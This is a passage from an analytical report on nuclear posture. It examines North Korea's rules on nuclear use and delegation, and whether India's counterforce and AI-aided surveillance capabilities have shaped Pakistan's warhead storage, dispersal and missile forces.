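Kim takes military AI seriously. At the party congress in February 2026, he ordered the development of AI and space technology for national defence, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026). But that order concerned how North Korea's own forces could use AI. The country's tunnels and mobile launchers were a sensible precaution against ordinary air reconnaissance long before software could search satellite images.

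### Early use

The law and the talk of pre-emption show that North Korea wants its enemies to believe it would use nuclear weapons early, but not whether Kim would do so, since he could make the threat just to deter an attack. The exercises are better evidence of what he would do because they train crews to carry out the threat.

According to the Atlantic Council's *Preparing for and countering limited nuclear attacks in East Asia* (2026), the risk of a limited North Korean nuclear attack will probably increase over the coming decade. Moon (2026), in *Implications of the Iran War for Security on the Korean Peninsula*, expects North Korea to improve its ability to strike American bases in South Korea and Japan pre-emptively. Destroying those bases would protect North Korea's launchers and leaders, and would also help it in a conventional war. Fear of losing its launchers probably adds to the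 pressure to use nuclear weapons early, but the public evidence for the other motives is stronger.

### Launch on warning

There is little sign that North Korea plans to launch on warning. In APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, South Korean defence researcher Lee Sangkyu describes the country's early-warning system as weak. Even a crew that could launch in 12 minutes would be too slow to beat a ballistic missile fired from South Korea. The 2022 law's phrase about an attack "on the horizon" avoids this problem by letting Kim act on a judgement about what the enemy intends, before there is any missile to detect. This is more dangerous than launching on warning.

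### Delegation

Under the constitution that North Korea revised in March 2026, Kim commands the nuclear forces and "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state's nuclear command organisation. South Korea released the text in May, and North Korea posted it in November, as Reddy (2026) reported in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*. Fox News reported that the revised policy orders an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. That description closely matches the 2022 law, whereas the constitution's delegation clause only allows Kim to delegate.

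Analysts disagree about whether the clause reflects a new plan. The Institute for the Study of War calls it North Korea's first mention of nuclear delegation and sees it as a possible answer to Kill Chain and the threat to the leadership. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), it probably makes public a plan that has existed for years. In 2022, Lee warned against reading the automatic-strike clause as delegation. He thought it pointed to an automated system like the Soviet Perimeter, but expected North Korea to try to build one only in the long term. Until North Korea has such a system, someone other than Kim would have to order the strike if he were dead or cut off, so 38 North's view is more plausible.

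The timing does not show whether the Iran war played a part. The parliament met in March, weeks after the attack on Iran began, but 38 North thinks the text combines changes made at several sessions since 2021.

Fear for the launchers could indirectly encourage delegation. The Institute for the Study of War notes that crews who move to remote areas to avoid destruction may lose contact with headquarters. But the constitution lets Kim delegate only to a central organisation, not to the crews. If he died and the organisation survived, it could order retaliation, but crews who had lost contact with it would not receive the order.

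Nobody outside North Korea knows whether Kim has given anyone this authority in practice. Young doubts that he would ever give up full control of his military. Bowers and Hiim thought he kept tight control in peacetime but could not say what he would do in a crisis. They also judged that North Korea's technical safeguards against unauthorised launch were probably rudimentary. If Kim did pass authority to field commanders, little might therefore stop one of them from firing by mistake.

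## Has this fear changed Pakistan's nuclear posture?

Much of the debate about a disarming strike on Pakistan goes back to *India's Counterforce Temptations*, a 2019 article by Clary and Narang. They argue that some Indian officials want the option of disarming Pakistan and that India has been acquiring much of what it would need, but they doubt that a strike would work. Pakistan therefore has some reason to fear one, but it is harder to show that this fear has shaped its forces, because India's army and missile defences give Pakistan other reasons for most of the same changes.

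### Why would India want to disarm Pakistan?

In its official doctrine, which dates from 2003, India promises not to use nuclear weapons first and threatens massive retaliation for any nuclear attack, even one on Indian troops. The Indian army had concluded from a standoff in 2001–02 that it mobilised too slowly to punish Pakistan for terrorist attacks, so it drew up plans, known as Cold Start, for quick, limited invasions. Pakistan responded with the Nasr, the battlefield missile it first tested in 2011.

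Clary and Narang explain why this left Indian leaders with two bad options. If a Nasr hit Indian troops, India could retaliate against Pakistani cities and kill millions of people, but many doubt it would carry out that threat. It could instead respond in kind, but Pakistan would still have its long-range missiles and could use them against Indian cities. A disarming strike offers a third option. India could leave the battlefield missiles for later, since they can't threaten its major cities, and concentrate on the longer-range weapons, of which there are perhaps several dozen.

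Several senior Indians have shown interest in this option. Shivshankar Menon, national security adviser until 2014, wrote in 2016 that Pakistani use of a tactical nuclear weapon would free India to undertake a "comprehensive first strike". He also described a "gray area" in which India might strike first if it was certain that an enemy launch was imminent. B. S. Nagal, a retired general who had commanded India's nuclear forces, went further in 2019. He wanted real-time surveillance, day and night and in all weather, so that India could track and destroy nuclear weapons, including those "underground or deployed in field areas". Manohar Parrikar, then defence minister, asked in 2016 why he should bind himself to no first use, but said he was speaking personally.

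None of these statements is government policy, and Menon and Nagal wrote after leaving their posts. Clary and Narang take them seriously because the government had many chances to disown them and did not. Nagal's proposal should worry Pakistan most, because it requires India to find launchers that have already dispersed.

### What has India acquired?

The table extends Clary and Narang's comparison of 2003 and 2018 to 2026, using SIPRI's latest warhead estimate and India's official satellite list.

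| | 2003 | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | 30–40 | 130–140 | About 190 |
| Resolution of India's best camera satellite | 5.8 m | 0.65 m | About 0.3 m |
| India's own radar satellites | None | 2 | 4 |
| Range of its longest-range surveillance drones | 300 km | 1,000 km | 1,000 km, with larger drones on order |

The drones may matter most. Clary and Narang describe how a single drone with moving-target radar could circle over a suspected storage site, detect each vehicle that left, image it by radar as it moved and follow any that looked like a launcher. India has also begun to seal missiles in canisters, probably with their warheads attached. Former officers told Clary and Narang that part of the force could be ready within minutes. Pakistan might once have noticed India assembling its weapons before an attack, but it may no longer get that warning.

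India might not have to destroy every missile. Clary and Narang suppose that it destroyed 90% of Pakistan's longer-range weapons and about five missiles survived. Five would normally be enough to deter an Indian leader, unless he thought missile defences could stop them all. Indian developers claimed that their system would intercept a missile 99.8% of the time, which would give a 99% chance of stopping all five. Clary and Narang do not believe the claim. If each interception had an 80% chance of success, the chance of stopping all five would be 33%.

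They also doubt that India could strike enough targets. Pakistan could scatter its nuclear-capable aircraft in a crisis, so India would need 89 warheads for the aircraft alone: two for each of 11 main air bases, and one for each of 24 other airfields with long runways and 43 with shorter ones. India would also have to strike underground sites that might be empty, and Pakistan could add decoy launchers cheaply. In a policy brief that May, Clary and Narang (2019) called India "far from" able to carry out such strikes, but warned that merely pursuing the option created dangerous incentives to strike first.

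The main rival explanation for India's purchases is China. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *China-India Brief #268* says that much of India's effort to strengthen its deterrent is aimed at China. That is convincing for long-range missiles and submarines, but less so for accurate missiles with ranges of a few hundred kilometres, which can reach many Pakistani bases but few important Chinese targets. Clary and Narang also consider whether Indian scientists are building whatever they can, or whether India is bluffing to make Pakistan overspend. They reject both ideas, partly because a country with many unmet military needs would be unlikely to pay for such precise weapons without a purpose.

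By 2026 India had more warheads and better satellites, but it apparently still could not watch Pakistan continuously. In June R. K. S. Bhadauria, a former head of the Indian air force, said that India "should be able to have persistent" surveillance, according to NewKerala. CENJOWS (2026), an Indian military think tank, claims that AI and advanced surveillance helped India act faster than Pakistan in May 2025. That fighting was a poor test of India's ability to hunt mobile launchers, since the bases India struck do not move. The Hoover Institution (2026) also judges that India did better than Pakistan, but calls India's new approach "far from decisive".

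### What do Pakistanis say about it?

Pakistani officials seldom admit to worrying about their launchers. In June 2026 the Foreign Office said it was "not surprised" by reports that India had deployed nuclear warheads with operational forces (ARY News, *Pakistan not surprised by India nuclear warhead deployment*, 2026). Khalid Kidwai, a retired general, advises the National Command Authority, which controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons. He sounded confident in a speech published in CISS's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapon Program* (2025), the record of a seminar at an Islamabad think tank. He said that firing missiles from a safe distance and relying on drones "are not battle-winning strategies", and that Pakistan's air force now dominated the skies.

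An official has reason to sound relaxed, because admitting that India could find the launchers might encourage an attack. Adil Sultan, then an officer in the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the arsenal, had sounded more concerned in 2018, when he wrote that India's nuclear expansion "would compel its adversaries to take remedial measures". He did not say that tracking was the reason.

The seminar's speakers also claimed that Pakistan had stopped 77 Indian drones in May 2025 and shot down a Heron surveillance drone. The seminar's record is openly partisan about the fighting. But if Pakistan can shoot down Herons, India will find it hard to keep one circling over a storage site until it has suppressed Pakistan's air defences.

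Academics and think tanks discuss the threat more openly. Khan, Masood and Saqib (2025), writing in a Pakistani defence university's journal, say that India's strategic non-nuclear weapons will give it "a greater edge in counterforce and first-strike scenarios". CISS (2026) calculates that India's three missile submarines could carry 48 warheads. It says India's move to ready-to-use weapons could lead Pakistan to make its own forces more survivable.

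Rabia Akhtar, a professor at the University of Lahore, gives the fullest account in *Stability under Pressure* (2026). She writes that India's growing ability to attack nuclear forces puts pressure on Pakistan to disperse and conceal its own and to strengthen its command system. She lists AI-enabled surveillance among the threats, but is mainly concerned that it would give leaders less time to think, and that a misread signal or false alarm could lead them to escalate too early. She adds that AI-aided disinformation already made events harder to verify in May 2025.

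Other Pakistani writers share the general concern about AI. Akhtar and Mahmood (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies and Deterrence Stability in South Asia*, name AI-supported surveillance as a disruptive technology, alongside autonomous weapons. Tariq (2026), in *Secure Today, Vulnerable Tomorrow*, worries about AI's effects on human judgement and escalation. But the fear is not universal. *Can Full Spectrum Deterrence Keep Up The Strategic Equilibrium In South Asia?* (2026), in The Friday Times, assumes that second-strike forces are stable and raises the concern that they make limited wars more likely. A writer who thought India could soon find the launchers would be unlikely to make that assumption.

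This is good evidence that Pakistani strategists have noticed the problem, but weak evidence that it has affected decisions, because none of these writers shows that the National Command Authority changed the force in response.

### Guarding the warheads or hiding them

Pakistan's separate warhead stores make theft and accidents less likely but give India fewer targets to destroy. This would be a problem even if India's surveillance never improved. Suppose Pakistan kept 100 warheads in five stores and India had an independent 90% chance of destroying each store. India would destroy all five 59% of the time. If Pakistan instead put each warhead on its own launcher and India had the same chance against each launcher, ten warheads would still survive on average, but India would destroy all 100 only about once in 38,000 attempts.

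Dispersal also carries a risk of loss and theft, which Clary and Narang warn is serious when weapons move around continuously in a country with many militants. If militants had a one in 100,000 chance of seizing a given weapon on a given day, keeping 100 weapons in the field for a month would carry a 3% risk of at least one theft. Pakistan would run that risk whenever it dispersed weapons in a crisis, even if India never meant to attack.

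One Indian proposal would make dispersal even more dangerous. In 2012 a task force of retired officials, including a former commander of India's nuclear forces, argued that an enemy begins nuclear use when it starts "mating component systems and deploying warheads with the intent of using them". By that definition, India could strike at that point without breaking its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Yet Pakistan would have to assemble and deploy its weapons just to protect them, and satellite images can't show why it is doing so. India has not adopted the proposal, but Pakistani planners can't be sure what an Indian leader would do in a crisis.

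If Pakistan waits, on the other hand, its crews may not have time to fetch the warheads, while an Indian missile already in its canister needs no such preparation. Better Indian surveillance makes both choices worse, because it helps India find the stores beforehand and see the convoys leave.

Underground stores partly solve this problem. The warheads stay under guard, and India would have to attack every suspected store without knowing which are empty. But Clary and Narang think some sites are large enough for dozens of launchers, so blocking the entrances to one store could trap a large part of the force.

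Pakistan could also put complete weapons on its launchers and rely on locks that open only with a code. Crews could then disperse without being able to fire on their own. India seems to be relying more on such controls as it stops storing warheads separately. But Pakistani crews would need the code from headquarters, and Nagal has proposed destroying Pakistan's command system and leadership to stop orders getting through. If the code never arrived, even launchers that survived could not fire.

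Pakistan seems to have kept tight control of its nuclear weapons in May 2025. Akhtar says that it never convened the National Command Authority, despite early reports that it would, and she interprets this as deliberate restraint. Warheads could have moved without a meeting, but Pakistan did not publicize any dispersal, even while Indian missiles were hitting its bases.

### What else explains Pakistan's weapons?

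The Nasr missile has little to do with fear of tracking. Pakistan tested it five years before Menon's book appeared, and speakers at the CISS seminar described tactical weapons as a way to close a "perceived gap" that India might use for a limited war. A government worried mainly about losing its launchers would probably not choose a missile with such a short range.

Indian missile defence also explains Pakistan's interest in multiple warheads better than fear of tracking does. When Pakistan tested the Ababeel, a missile designed to carry several warheads, in January 2017, it said the purpose was to defeat Indian defences. Putting several warheads on each missile can make an arsenal easier to destroy if the enemy can find the launchers. If India had an 80% chance of destroying each launcher, it would have a 7% chance of destroying 12 warheads spread across 12 launchers, but a 51% chance if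 Pakistan put four warheads on each of three launchers. Clary and Narang call this a feedback loop, in which Indian defences lead Pakistan to build missiles that India then has more reason to attack first. The loop will probably continue. In August 2025 Prime Minister Modi promised complete protection from air attack for all important places by 2035, according to Security Risks.

Submarines are a better response to the fear of tracking, because the sensors used to find trucks can't detect a submerged submarine. Akhtar says the Babur-3 cruise missile is valuable because it makes retaliation more credible. Clary and Narang predicted that fear of a disarming strike would speed up the move to sea. Yet the long pause in announced tests suggests that either the fear is not very urgent or the technical obstacles are large. The submarines would also have to leave Pakistani waters to bring a major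 Indian city within range, and India might attack those still in port at the start of a war.

This fear is most clearly linked to the growth of Pakistan's road-mobile missile force. Akhtar attributes that growth partly to India's "counterforce temptations" and partly to India's greater readiness to use force, but does not say how much each mattered. The new launchers could also serve in a conventional war.

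Pakistan's stockpile does not show the arms race that Clary and Narang expected. They estimated that Pakistan had 140 to 150 warheads and cited projections of up to 250 by 2025, but Kristensen and colleagues put the total at about 170 in 2025. By these estimates, India added 50 to 60 warheads from 2018 to 2026, while Pakistan added only 20 to 30. The Pakistani figure is uncertain, but the stockpile would probably have grown faster if fear of a disarming strike were driving production.

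Pakistan announced its newest force, the Army Rocket Force Command, in August 2025 to operate conventional missiles. The fighting with India three months earlier is a more obvious cause than fear of AI-enabled tracking. Kidwai called the force a response to modern battlefield needs and said it would raise the nuclear threshold by adding a step between ordinary operations and nuclear use, according to Dawn's *Nuclear arsenal keeps Indian designs in check* (2025). Quwa, a Pakistani defence publication, traces some of the wider conventional build-up to lessons from the war in Ukraine, which Pakistan was already applying before May 2025. Pakistan has also launched six satellites since May 2024, and Quwa describes them as part of a network for finding Indian targets.

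*How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (Tasleem, 2026) argues that Pakistan's leaders promised nuclear weapons would deter every kind of attack and that this promise proved false, according to IANS's summary in *Pakistan's nuclear deterrence promises under scrutiny as conventional military build-up rises* (2026). If Tasleem is right, Pakistan is buying conventional missiles because its nuclear weapons failed to prevent limited strikes, and this would be true whether or not India can find the nuclear weapons.

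The rocket force could still affect the survival of the nuclear launchers. Akhtar hopes that a separate command will distinguish conventional missiles more clearly from nuclear ones, which should make India less likely to mistake one for the other in a limited war. But the clearer distinction might also help India work out which launchers are nuclear, making them easier to attack in a nuclear war.

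### Early use, launch on warning and delegation

Pakistan has no declared nuclear doctrine, as Stimson Center's *25 Years After Kargil* notes, but it has long threatened to use nuclear weapons first. The best guide to when it might do so is the four thresholds Kidwai listed during the 2001–02 standoff: loss of territory, serious damage to the armed forces, economic strangulation and domestic destabilisation. He said in 2025 that they remained valid for all-out war but needed review. All four fit a weaker country facing a larger army. If India destroyed many launchers with conventional weapons, Pakistan might treat this as serious damage to its forces, but that threshold covers much more than the loss of launchers.

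Fear of a disarming strike might have more effect on how many missiles Pakistan fires early in a war. Without that fear, Pakistan could fire one or two Nasr missiles at invading troops and hold the rest back as a threat. But if it expected a comprehensive Indian strike in reply, it would have a reason to fire its long-range missiles at the same time. Clary and Narang consider this the main danger, because India would then want to attack before Pakistan fired its first Nasr. The pressure on Pakistan to use its missiles before losing them would come from the combination of a conventional invasion and the fear that India could track them.

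Recent events suggest that the nuclear threshold has risen, at least for limited strikes. Pakistan answered with conventional weapons in 2025 and then built a force to do so again. Dawn's *How South Asian military calculus has changed after May 2025* (2026) reports that India and Pakistan now see room for conventional escalation without nuclear use. That makes early nuclear use less likely in a short exchange, but a longer one would expose more launchers.

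There is little sign that Pakistan plans to launch on warning, which is impractical while it stores its warheads separately from its missiles. If Pakistan began keeping some missiles ready with warheads attached, as India apparently has, this obstacle would disappear, perhaps without outsiders noticing.

The evidence for delegation is also thin. Kristensen (2016), in *Pakistan's Evolving Nuclear Weapons Infrastructure*, wrote that short-range weapons raise important questions about launch authority in a crisis, but he did not report that Pakistan had delegated it. Pakistan has a reason to consider delegation because the headquarters of all three armed services and of the Strategic Plans Division are within 150 km of the border. Indian proposals to attack the command system strengthen that reason, but Pakistan would face this threat to the people who give the orders even if India could not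 find any of its launchers.

### How does Pakistan compare with North Korea?

The two countries face different searchers and would lose control of their weapons in different ways.

| | Pakistan | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Main searcher | India, with few radar satellites and a large country to search | United States and South Korea, with many satellites and a small country to search |
| Warning that a crisis is coming | About two weeks in 2025 | Perhaps a month, if the United States first sends reinforcements |
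| Warning of an incoming missile | Minutes | Minutes |
| Peacetime storage of warheads | Probably apart from the missiles | Mostly unknown |
| Authority over nuclear use | National Command Authority | Kim Jong Un, who may delegate to a central body |
| Main danger when weapons disperse | Theft, or officers acting alone | Crews losing contact, with few safeguards against firing |

Pakistan has less reason than North Korea to fear that an enemy will find its launchers after they disperse, at least until India's planned satellites are in orbit. For now, an attack on Pakistan's storage sites and garrisons is a greater threat, and India could carry one out without tracking any launchers.

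A longer political warning probably helps North Korea more than Pakistan. Pakistan could have assembled and dispersed many weapons in the two weeks between the terrorist attack of 22 April 2025 and India's first strikes on 7 May. But most such crises will probably not threaten its nuclear force, and dispersing its weapons every time would repeatedly expose them to theft. North Korea has less reason to fear theft and might disperse its weapons as soon as American reinforcements began to arrive.

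Control over the weapons also affects how quickly a frightened leader can use them. If North Korea's Kim Jong Un keeps complete warheads near his missiles, he could order their use in the first hours of a war, as long as his orders got through. Pakistan's separate storage makes an impulsive launch less likely but also gives India time to attack the stores and the convoys.
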